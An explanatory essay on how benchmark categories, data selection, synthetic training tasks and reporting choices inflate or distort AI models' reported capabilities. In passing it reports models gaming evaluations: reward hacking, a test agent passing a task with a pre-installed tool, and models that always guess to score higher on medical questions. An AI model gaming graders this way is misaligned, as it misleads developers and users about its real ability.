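# How benchmark categories shape AI training and reported capability

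## Benchmarks, capability categories and what makes a test valid

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or pictures to label, and the result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of correct answers. Benchmarks are fairly cheap and quick to run, so developers use them throughout a model's development and publish the results when they release the model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes how the use of these scores has spread to marketing and, more recently, to law.

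Developers usually report benchmark scores under categories. Each category is named after a capability, such as "reasoning", and contains one or more benchmarks. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic reports GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, under "graduate-level reasoning", and SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, under "agentic coding", which means coding where the model takes many steps on its own.

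Developers also train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. This can build the capability the category is named for, but it can also raise the score without improving the capability much. Over time, it can make the category itself seem better founded than it is. In the 1950s, psychologists worked on the underlying problem of how to tell what a test measures, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

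### From tasks passed to a decision

People often treat success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, as a sign of reasoning. Suppose a model answers 15 of 20 such problems correctly. Its score of 75 per cent is hard to dispute unless there are mistakes in the answer key or the marking. Reporting that score under the heading "reasoning" adds an interpretation but no new measurement. People may then use the label to support a broader claim, such as that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert does, and make decisions based on that claim. A company might buy the model to price insurance, a school might let it teach, or a regulator might place it in a stricter class. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, benchmarks are among the indicators for deciding which general-purpose models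 pose a systemic risk, and the developers of those models have heavier obligations.

Decision-makers usually care about a system's mathematical ability and very little about its olympiad score. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, while AI researchers mostly report scores as if score and capability were the same thing.

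How much this matters depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues compare two claims that someone might make from a model's olympiad results: that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, and that it has reached expert human level in mathematical reasoning. They judge the first claim reasonable because the problems share techniques. Olympiad problems seldom require linear algebra itself, though, so even this claim is worth checking. The claim about expert reasoning requires a much larger inference. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) calls the premise behind such inferences the transferability assumption: that good performance on a benchmark justifies inferring the broader capability. When people leave this assumption unstated, the gap between score and capability is easy to miss.

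### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability that people say it measures. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the idea its first full treatment in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct, in their sense, is an attribute, such as anxiety or reasoning, that psychologists postulate and expect to show up in test results, but that no single observation can define.

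Their worked example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such relation.) That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might equally well measure academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate with fellow students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), and have almost no relation to social class or career aims. The lack of correlation with class and career aims is evidence against ambition, and the case for anxiety rests on all the findings together.

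So validity belongs to an interpretation more than to a test. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same olympiad score may be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Writers on testing classify the evidence for validity differently, but five kinds recur, and all of them apply to the idea that olympiad problems test reasoning.

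Content evidence shows how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. For a reasoning test, this requires defining the whole range of tasks that call for reasoning and showing that the test samples that range fairly. Olympiad problems cover the range poorly because they leave out common sense, adaptability and the monitoring of one's own thinking. Benchmark developers often don't define the range at all. Bean, Hafner and colleagues report in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* that about half of the benchmark papers they reviewed did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure.

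Criterion evidence is agreement with an outside standard that the evaluator already trusts. For example, an evaluator might give the same models a university algebra exam and check whether those that do well on olympiad problems also do well on the exam. When the standard is a later outcome, the agreement is predictive evidence. An evaluator might check whether models with higher olympiad scores in the spring make fewer mistakes in engineers' calculations in the autumn. Someone who wants only the forecast needs no further evidence. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, so long as the block test predicts something he does care about. The word "reasoning" adds nothing to such a forecast, and a buyer with one fixed use in mind may be better off without it.

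There is no trusted standard for checking a claim about reasoning in general, so the evidence has to come from how different tests relate to each other. Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same capability. For example, models that solve olympiad problems should also do well on logic puzzles and on the analysis of legal arguments. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insist that the methods really differ. Agreement between two very similar methods shows reliability, which means roughly that the measurement is repeatable. Two sets of competition problems that rank models alike are therefore weaker evidence than a set of competition problems and a set of legal arguments that do so.

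A test has discriminant evidence when its results do not closely match those of tests for other capabilities. If a reasoning test ranks models exactly as a factual recall test does, the rankings give no grounds for claiming that it measures reasoning. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts had correlations with one another of 0.23 to 0.31, which alone would be weak evidence of convergence. But each part had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of a general mental-alertness test that used a similar kind of task. The parts of the social test had more in common with the general test than with each other, which undermined the case for a separate social intelligence.

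Language models make this requirement hard to meet. Larger models tend to do better on many tasks at once, and Kearns finds that the "capabilities" that standard statistical methods extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Scores on reasoning tests will then correlate with one another, but also with scores on many other kinds of test. Methods for checking validity can also conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applies two of them to the same set of economic benchmarks and gets opposite results. A structural test checks whether the benchmarks still group together after what they share with all the others is removed. A predictive test checks whether a detailed summary of the other benchmarks predicts their scores better than a single general index does. The paper recommends that anyone who claims validity should name the test behind the claim, which seems right.

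### Three stages of training

The meaning of a benchmark score depends partly on what the model was trained on. A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. It learns a good deal of its mathematics at this stage, and may also learn some published olympiad solutions.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences among answers to adjust the model. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), these steps turn a text predictor into a system that follows requests reliably.

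Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards replaces the human judge with a program. The model produces many attempts at a problem, the program checks each one (for example, by comparing the final answer with a key or by running the code), and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can often check whether an answer is correct. Benchmarks in these subjects are also easy to mark.

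### Contamination, task familiarity, Goodhart's law and circularity

People often run together several distinct reasons why a high score may mislead. The remedies differ, so the distinctions are worth some care.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains a benchmark's questions or answers, or close copies of them. If the pretraining data included a web page with last year's olympiad problems and their solutions, the model may reproduce a solution instead of working one out. This can happen without anyone cheating, and Bean and colleagues regard contamination as "basically inevitable" given the size of pretraining datasets.

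Task familiarity is how much a model has practised the kind of task in a benchmark, whether or not it saw the actual questions. A developer might train a model on a hundred thousand competition problems and leave out every problem in the test. This avoids contamination, but the model still has an advantage over one without that practice. Like a student who has worked through old exam papers, it gains some mathematical skill and some knack for the test, such as a feel for the usual tricks and the expected form of an answer. How much each contributes has to be tested empirically, because the score alone does not show it.

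Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to track its object less well once people optimise for the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is apt to break down when someone starts to use it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, the simplest of which requires no bad faith. In this mechanism, the measured score is M = G + ε, where G is the ability one wants and ε is random noise, so selecting the highest M tends to select a high ε too. If a developer compares many versions of a model on olympiad problems, ability and noise are both normally distributed, and noise accounts for half of the variance in the scores, then a version that scores ten points above the average is expected to be only five points above average in ability.

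The same setting also illustrates the remaining mechanisms. A relation between score and ability that held among ordinary models may fail at extreme scores. Someone may raise the score without improving the ability, as a teacher would by altering students' marks. Or a party with its own aims, such as a developer seeking headlines, may exploit the measure.

Kalaitzidis contrasts Goodhart's law with circularity. Goodhart's law assumes a stable target, so mathematical reasoning stays the same while the olympiad score becomes a worse measure of it. In circularity, the target itself changes, because developers fit their systems to the test and everyone else fits the definition of the capability to it. Suppose developers build models to solve olympiad problems, and commentators gradually come to use "reasoning" to mean solving well-posed problems with checkable answers. The score will then track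 "reasoning" very well, but only because the word has come to mean what the test measures. Kalaitzidis borrows the idea of a moving target from the philosopher Ian Hacking.

Hacking calls this the "looping effect". *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, describes how classifying people changes them, and how the changed people then alter the classification. When a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality around 1970, a patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and large numbers of personalities had become part of the standard picture of the disorder. Hacking was writing about people, who can find out how others classify them and act on it. Drabek (2010) contrasts them with quarks, which do not interact with the terms physicists apply to them. A language model falls between the two. It need not register the label "reasoning" for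 the looping effect to occur, because its developers know the label and change the model accordingly. The analogy therefore depends on evidence that developers do respond to categories in this way.

A shift in meaning is not always a fault, either. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. At first people could trust it only because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt, but they later trusted it over the feeling because other evidence supported it. Samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, the pressure of a gas varied almost linearly with the mercury reading, and eventually a theory of heat explained why. A benchmark might in principle become as trustworthy, but it would need similar independent support, which agreement among people who had all adapted to the benchmark would not provide.

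### What to ask of a category score

Readers can ask of any score reported under a category name what claim it is meant to support and what besides the named capability could have produced it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that authors state the intended interpretation, the test procedure and the decision at stake before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in capability. If authors leave these out, readers have to reconstruct them.

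A sensible first check is whether a benchmark's tasks match the capability it is said to measure, since a perfect olympiad score is weak evidence of reasoning if the problems cover only a small part of it. If the match is good enough, the next check is how much of the score comes from preparation, whether through contamination or practice on similar tasks. The third is whether the model can use the concepts it can define and explain, which a correct explanation does not guarantee. These checks are of limited use without some knowledge of what the developer trained the model on and how it chose, ran and labelled the tests it reported.

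## How a benchmark becomes a training target

A benchmark can shape a model even when none of its questions enter the training data. It becomes a training target once developers select data, rewards or model versions to raise its score. They can do this directly by using benchmark questions to choose pretraining documents, writing practice tasks in the benchmark's format, or rewarding the model for passing tests of the same kind. Less directly, they can compare finished versions by score, or ask a team to improve a category without specifying how.

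### Choosing documents that resemble the questions

Web text varies a great deal in usefulness, so developers filter it before pretraining, and any filter needs some idea of what a good document is. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a July 2025 paper from Apple, uses an unusually explicit definition, under which a good document is one that resembles benchmark questions. The researchers call their method benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR).

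The method starts with a sample of 10 million documents, less than 0.1 per cent of the pool. It converts the documents and the benchmark examples into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. For each of more than 14,000 benchmark examples, it then ranks all the sampled documents from nearest to furthest. If r_ij is the rank of document j for example i, the document's score is S_j = max_i v(r_ij), where v assigns higher values to better ranks. A document therefore scores well if it is very close to one example, even if it is far from all the others. Models trained on documents chosen this way had an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for models trained on documents with a good average rank.

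Scoring billions of documents this way would take too much compute, so the researchers train a small, fast classifier to predict whether a document would score in the top 10 per cent. They run it over the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring documents, up to a tenth of the text.

The selected documents are not copies of the benchmark questions, since even the top-ranked ones had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest benchmark example, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The examples used for selection also came from the benchmarks' training portions, which are separate from the test questions. Selecting documents to match the test questions instead hardly changed average accuracy (62.4 per cent against 62.3). Skipping the step that removes test text from the pool made just as little difference. Contamination therefore explains very little of the gain, which came from giving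 the model more text of a relevant kind.

To measure that gain, they trained more than 500 models, using between 10^19 and 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the arithmetic steps in a training run). They then fitted curves relating compute to accuracy on ten standard benchmarks and used them to calculate a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means that a method reaches the same accuracy with half the compute. Compared with DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter, BETR's multiplier was 2.1 overall, with 1.8 on one pool of web text and 2.5 on another. Compared with no filtering, it was 4.7 overall but varied by benchmark, from 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to 1.8 on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. The researchers suggest that filtering helps most when the relevant knowledge is contained in particular documents.

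Training towards a single benchmark produced models with very uneven abilities. A model trained on text resembling WinoGrande questions scored 27.7 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, where guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. A model trained on text resembling MMLU questions scored 53.0 per cent.

To separate the target from the test, the researchers then aimed BETR at 39 other benchmarks and evaluated the result on the original ten. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) averaged 65.0 per cent, about the same as DCLM-Baseline at 64.8, while a model aimed at the ten reached 66.5. On the 39 other benchmarks, the model aimed at the ten fell from first to last, scoring 44.2 against 46.3 for DCLM-Baseline and 46.4 for the model aimed at the 39. The same reversal appeared in the second pool of text.

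The researchers describe this as a case of Goodhart's law. The ten benchmarks cover world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, so someone might reasonably have taken them for a fair sample of general ability. Increasing the number of other target benchmarks from one to five left accuracy on the ten flat, but adding more improved it steadily.

The two-point gap is modest, and the models were small by 2026 standards. The experiments used English text without code, and the researchers did not check whether the differences persist after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also found that the best share of text to keep rises with compute, from about 3 per cent at 10^20 FLOPs to about 30 per cent at 10^23. Narrow filtering may therefore matter less for the largest models.

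### Writing practice tasks in the benchmark's format

Developers who can't find suitable training material can make it. Terminal-Bench tests agents (models that act over many steps) on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a terminal, such as debugging a program or administering a system. Good training material for these tasks is scarce, and more than a dozen recent methods generate it automatically.

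*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes one of these methods in detail. The paper comes from Alibaba and two Chinese universities. Each of its training tasks is a package in Terminal-Bench's format, containing an instruction, a working computer environment, a reference solution, a verifier (the program that checks the result) and settings for running the task. The agent sees only the instruction and the environment.

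AI agents build the tasks. A planner decides what kinds of professional work the collection still lacks. A researcher reads real documentation, code and bug reports and drafts a task, and a builder turns the draft into a package. Another agent that did not help build the task then attempts it. Its attempt is reviewed for leaked answers, unfair scoring and work that the builder mistakenly did in advance.

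In one task, the agent had to calibrate observations from a radio telescope, but the environment included a tool that already did the numerical fitting, and the test agent passed by running it. The builder then removed the fitting routines so that later agents would have to do the fitting themselves. After a task passes the review, another agent can also expand it by adding requirements that depend on earlier results.

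This process produced 1,535 tasks. Another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each task twice, and Zou and colleagues kept 2,852 of the transcripts, including some failed attempts that showed a useful diagnosis or recovery from a mistake. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on these transcripts. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 46.8 to 60.7 per cent.

Before training, they screened the tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. They searched for shared runs of 13 or 14 words and found none. They then used several measures of similar wording to select the 190 most suspicious of roughly five million possible pairs of tasks and test items. A language model read these pairs and classified none as copies or close paraphrases.

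That is fairly good evidence against contamination by the new tasks, but it doesn't show whether the original Qwen model's pretraining data included Terminal-Bench items. The screen also can't detect task familiarity, because the reviewing model had instructions to ignore shared tools, terminology and ways of working. Creating that kind of familiarity was much of the project's aim. It extends to the harness, the software through which a model works during a test. DeepSeek's model produced the transcripts in a harness called Terminus 2, which Zou and colleagues also used for the Terminal-Bench results. Some of the gain may come from practice with that software rather than better terminal work in general, and the paper gives no way to separate the two.

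### Using the grader as a reward

Zou and colleagues trained their model to imitate transcripts, so their verifiers did not directly shape what it learned. Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's results as the training signal, so a test needs very little change to become a training task.

In a benchmark of N automatically graded tasks, each task i has a grader V_i that inspects the final state s_i the model leaves behind and returns a number, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The benchmark score is the average of these numbers, (1/N) Σ V_i(s_i). Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards needs exactly this kind of function to grade the model's attempts. The only difference is that training uses the numbers to update the model instead of just recording them.

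Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, state as a general rule that a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. They observe that leading evaluation platforms such as Harbor also serve as platforms for reinforcement learning. An evaluation platform suits both uses because it sets up the environment, gives the agent its instruction, records what the agent does and runs the grader, and a training run repeats these steps many times.

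Some benchmarks are hard to use as training targets because they need human judges. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, to be graded by experts, and it would be too expensive to have them grade every attempt in a large training run. But Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report GDPval results from a version graded by a language model. That version is much cheaper to run, and it also provides the kind of grader that training needs.

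A faulty grader does more harm when it is used to reward a model in training than when it is used to test one. If the grader sometimes accepts wrong answers, the test score is somewhat too high. Training with the same grader makes the model more likely to give those wrong answers.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can keep the actual test questions out of reinforcement learning and still train on very similar tasks. How similar the tasks are depends on which environments developers decide to build. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, discussed this choice in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said developers hardly had to choose their data for pretraining, because they wanted all of it, but in reinforcement learning they have to decide what the model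 should practise, and the possibilities are almost endless. He thinks some developers take ideas from the evaluations because they want good results when the model is released.

### Comparing versions and setting goals for teams

Developers can also use a benchmark to choose which result to keep, without training on it. The DCLM-Baseline filter was developed this way. It selects web pages that resemble either posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms or examples from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions and answers. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the filter's designers chose candidate sets of good examples by hand and tested them against benchmarks before settling on these two. The filter doesn't use benchmark questions, but its designers kept it because it raised benchmark scores. Other methods of selecting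 data were developed similarly, some with only one or two benchmarks as a guide.

Each comparison between model versions gives developers little information, because it yields only one or a few scores. The benchmark's influence builds up over many rounds of comparison, and part of each winning version's lead is luck.

Selection by score can also favour the wrong behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues mention models that always guess, which do better on multiple-choice medical questions but are worse for clinical decisions. If a question has four options and a wrong answer is not penalised, a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version will keep the one that guesses, though a doctor would probably prefer the one that admits ignorance.

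Team goals are the least direct route. A company that reports results under "agentic coding" has an obvious reason to make one group responsible for that category, and the group can then use any of the other methods. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, writes in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025) that teams in the laboratories build training environments close to the areas that benchmarks cover. Sutskever likewise describes teams whose whole job is to produce new environments. Neither mentions goals set by category, so the claim that companies set them is an inference, though a small one.

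A category might be a better goal than a single benchmark. A team told to improve "coding" can train its model on tasks that no benchmark contains. Whether it does depends on how the company judges the team's success, and the easiest way is to use the benchmarks already listed in that category.

### What companies have disclosed

Researchers at Apple published BETR in full, and Zou and colleagues published their procedure, including the prompts. Their papers show that the methods work and that people inside large companies have tried them, but not that Apple or Alibaba used them for the models in their products.

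In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Sebastian Raschka writes that all the major laboratories began to focus on synthetic data, better data mixes and domain-specific data in 2024. He names reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the main focus of 2025. A developer could use any of these techniques to target a benchmark, but could equally use them to improve a model in ways that no benchmark measures.

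The claim that leading developers base their training environments on particular evaluations is still an inference. Sutskever prefaces his account of the environment teams with "From what I hear", and he offers the link to evaluations as one possible explanation of a puzzle. Karpathy states the link as fact but gives no examples. Kapoor and colleagues, most of whom work at universities and research institutes, infer it from the growing resemblance between training runs and benchmarks. Agreement among well-informed people is some evidence for the claim, but they may all have heard the same things from others in the industry.

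An outsider with the complete training dataset could easily misjudge what its makers were aiming at. In the BETR experiments, the version aimed at the 39 benchmarks and DCLM-Baseline had only 32 per cent of their selected documents in common, yet they produced models with nearly identical scores. The two BETR versions, which had different targets, had 47 per cent in common but produced models with different strengths. A record of which scores the makers looked at while building the dataset would be more useful.

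### Gaming the measure or setting a goal

Sutskever was trying to explain why models do so well on hard evaluations while their economic effect lags behind. He described a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. He suggested that the gap arises partly because researchers take inspiration from evaluations when they design training, which he thinks they do inadvertently. Patel went further, replying that he liked the idea that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers" who focus too much on evaluations. Reward hacking normally refers to a model earning its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

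Karpathy is more severe. He reports a general "loss of trust in benchmarks" and describes training on the test set as "a new art form". He argues that nearly all benchmarks are tasks with checkable answers, so developers can immediately apply reinforcement learning or synthetic data to them. In his account, developers then build practice around the small areas that benchmarks cover, and the model becomes unusually strong in those areas but not elsewhere. It is hard to dispute that developers can train for benchmarks this way, but his argument doesn't show that companies "inevitably" do so.

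Researchers have also long treated benchmarks openly as goals. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who calls benchmarks the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of progress in machine learning because they give everyone a shared target. For example, Zou and colleagues could show that their model beat an earlier one by three points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with less than a tenth of the training transcripts, because both groups had used the same starting model, harness and test. Nguyen observes that progress in AI often owes less to theory than to experiments and benchmark results, so the field would find it hard to do without targets.

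The BETR researchers add that every filter has a target, whether or not its designers state it, because nobody can rank a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article by quality without some purpose in mind. On this view, an explicit target is better because other people can examine it and object to it.

Much of the disagreement is about how much practice on one kind of task improves performance on others. Sutskever says his explanation also requires models to generalise poorly. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models are like the first. If contest practice did make a model a good engineer, the source of the practice problems would hardly matter.

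The evidence on this is mixed. The near-chance MMLU score of the model aimed at WinoGrande fits Sutskever's picture, but Zou and colleagues found gains on all 12 of their benchmarks. The pass rate rose from 5.5 to 17.2 per cent on AutomationBench, which covers office automation, and the success rate rose from 20.5 to 31.8 per cent on VitaBench, which simulates services such as food delivery and travel booking. The gains in mathematics are less impressive than they look, since a rise from 86.7 to 93.3 per cent on the AIME 2025 competition amounts to two problems out of 30. All of these results come from tasks specified well enough to grade automatically. Results might differ on less clearly defined work, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want to add long real-world trials.

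It seems reasonable for a developer to aim at a benchmark if it says so. The problem is presenting the resulting score as independent evidence of the wider capability. The BETR researchers call their setup evaluation-aware when they aim at the benchmarks they will report, and evaluation-blind when they aim at others. An evaluation-aware score mainly shows how well the developer optimized for the benchmarks it targeted, while an evaluation-blind score is better evidence of ability beyond them. For a setup to count as evaluation-blind, the researchers keep the two sets of benchmarks separate and don't adjust the method after seeing the results, since doing so would make the setup evaluation-aware.

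## How developers choose, run and label the scores they report

After training a model, a developer decides which benchmarks to run, how to run them, which results to publish and how to label them. These choices don't change the model, but they can move a score by tens of points. The results usually appear in a launch table, beside the scores of the model's predecessor and a few rivals.

### Category labels in launch tables

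OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its flagship model of September 2026, includes a table of 40 rows in nine categories. Google DeepMind followed later that autumn with 17 rows in eight categories for Gemini 4 Carbon. The two companies sort their tests like this:

| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | "Coding": six rows, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 | "Agentic coding": three rows, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
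| Operating a computer | "Computer use": three rows | "Computer use": two rows |
| Office work | "Professional": seven rows, including AutomationBench | "Knowledge work": AutomationBench and Vending-Bench 2 |
| Science | "Academic" and "Science and health": eight rows | "Science and math": two rows |
| Security | "Cybersecurity": five rows | "Cybersecurity": three rows |
| Very long inputs | "Long context": MRCR v2 at two lengths | "Long context": GraphWalks |
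| Other | "Alignment": six rows; "Abstract reasoning": three rows | "General capabilities" and "Multimodal understanding": two rows each |

A category can rest on a single test, as "long context" does in both tables. In MRCR v2, a model has to find the right one of several similar passages in a long conversation. In GraphWalks, it has to trace connections through a network that the input describes. OpenAI reports 100 per cent and 96.3 per cent for Astra on MRCR v2, while Google reports 71.8 per cent for the same model on GraphWalks, with inputs of about the same length. Astra therefore seems to have almost no trouble with long inputs on OpenAI's page, but plenty of room for improvement on Google's. In May, Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash used MRCR v2 for this category. Google has since changed the test but kept the label. It may have had a good reason to change, since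 a test on which the best models score nearly 100 per cent can't show which of them is better.

Developers also label the same test differently. GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's graduate-level science questions, is "Academic" in OpenAI's table and "Scientific knowledge" in Google DeepMind's table for its smaller Gemma 4 models. Anthropic has called GPQA "graduate-level reasoning". A correct answer earns the same mark whether the model recalled it or worked it out, so a developer would need other evidence of how models reach their answers to choose between the knowledge and reasoning labels.

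Developers also choose which rivals to compare their models with. In OpenAI's table, 27 of the 40 rows include a score for another company's model. All six coding rows do, but only one of the six alignment rows and neither of the long-context rows. Some gaps have an innocent explanation. For example, OpenAI left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because those models refuse most of the questions. OpenAI also published results that favour its competitors, such as Fable 5.1's 65.0 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 57.2 per cent for Astra.

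An outsider can't tell which tests a developer ran but didn't report. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, as "somewhat selected" to favour the company's models. Dartmouth College staff, who compared models for the university's chat service, complain in *AI Model Benchmark Comparison* that each provider chooses which benchmarks to run and what to release.

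Two tables can give different scores for the same model on the same test. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, which sets scientific tasks in a command-line terminal, OpenAI reports 52.6 per cent for Fable 5.1 and Google reports 43.3. Google uses results marked "AA", apparently for the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is therefore 12 points in one table and 20 in the other.

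Such differences can also change how models rank. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, published when the model launched, puts Opus 5 at 68.8 per cent on the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7 per cent. OpenAI's September table puts Opus 5 at 73.7 per cent, ahead of Sol.

### The settings behind a score

*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post about launch scores, describes a benchmark result as a function of the model, settings, harness and scoring. In a launch table, the column headings usually give only the model, and the rest is in footnotes or a separate document.

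The harness supplies the model's instructions and tools and controls what the model can see of its earlier work. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports tests of different harnesses by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Multiple-choice questions leave less room for such effects but don't remove them. Epoch found that four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond used different prompts and temperatures (a setting for how random a model's word choices are). The same model scored between 74 and 80 per cent depending on the configuration.

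Reasoning effort controls how much text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", and Google generally used the highest available setting for rival models in its May document. Customers may use less effort. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, for example, gives "high" as that model's default, though Anthropic also offers a "max" setting. A maximum-effort score is reasonable evidence of what a model can do when cost doesn't matter much, but buyers who plan to use the default setting need the score at that setting.

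Developers also differ in how they count attempts. Google normally reports pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt, and averages several runs on smaller benchmarks to reduce noise. Pass@k instead counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so allowing more attempts raises the expected score, which averaging more runs does not. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* uses pass@5 for the visual benchmark ZeroBench, following that benchmark's leaderboard, and Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3 Deep Think uses pass@8 for a physics test.

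How much a pass@k score rises with more attempts depends on whether the model fails different tasks each time. On SRE-Bench, which tests the analysis of compiled software, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9 per cent chance of success, four attempts would solve about 96 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.441⁴). The actual figure is much lower because Sol kept failing many of the same tasks. A pass@k score is most useful to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can do this, but a patient asking for medical advice usually can't.

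Tools and limits can change the task. A model that can search the web during an exam needs less knowledge of its own, so OpenAI marks its Humanity's Last Exam row "w/ tools" and Google marks some Gemma rows "No tools". Limits on time or turns matter most for long tasks. On OpenAI's security test, built from recent software vulnerabilities, Sol scored 5.5 per cent under a limit of 300 turns and 11.5 per cent when it ran into fewer limits. The table shows only the lower score and leaves the other to a footnote, though Astra's 39.0 per cent is far ahead of both.

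The model named in a results table is sometimes not quite the system that was tested. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the older Opus 4.8 answered the Frontier-Bench requests that safety filters blocked for Opus 5. On two tests, the scores OpenAI reports for "Fable" come from Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. Both companies disclose this. Both choices can be defended, because Anthropic's score reflects what a customer would get with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, and OpenAI's scores show more of what the model can do.

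Many people use open models through providers, outside companies that run the models on their own servers. The choice of provider can affect a score even more than the harness does. Epoch tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers, and accuracy ranged from less than 40 per cent to around 80 per cent. Epoch traced the losses to faults such as cut-off answers, length limits lower than advertised and settings that were never passed to the model. Because these scores depend on how well the provider runs the model, they are a poor basis for judging the model's ability. Epoch also found that providers tend to serve newer models worse than established ones, so scores from the first days after a release are especially doubtful.

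Developers may also change how a benchmark is scored. Meta repaired faulty tests for three SWE-bench Verified problems before it scored its models, and Google used Gemini to mark answers to the 2025 chemistry olympiad. A repaired test is probably better than a broken one, but its results are no longer directly comparable with those from the original.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. OpenAI lists the benchmark under "Abstract reasoning".

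ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on the same semi-private games was 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can keep from one move to the next. Under the Standard harness, it keeps only the visible notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises the earlier part of a long session when space runs out (compaction).

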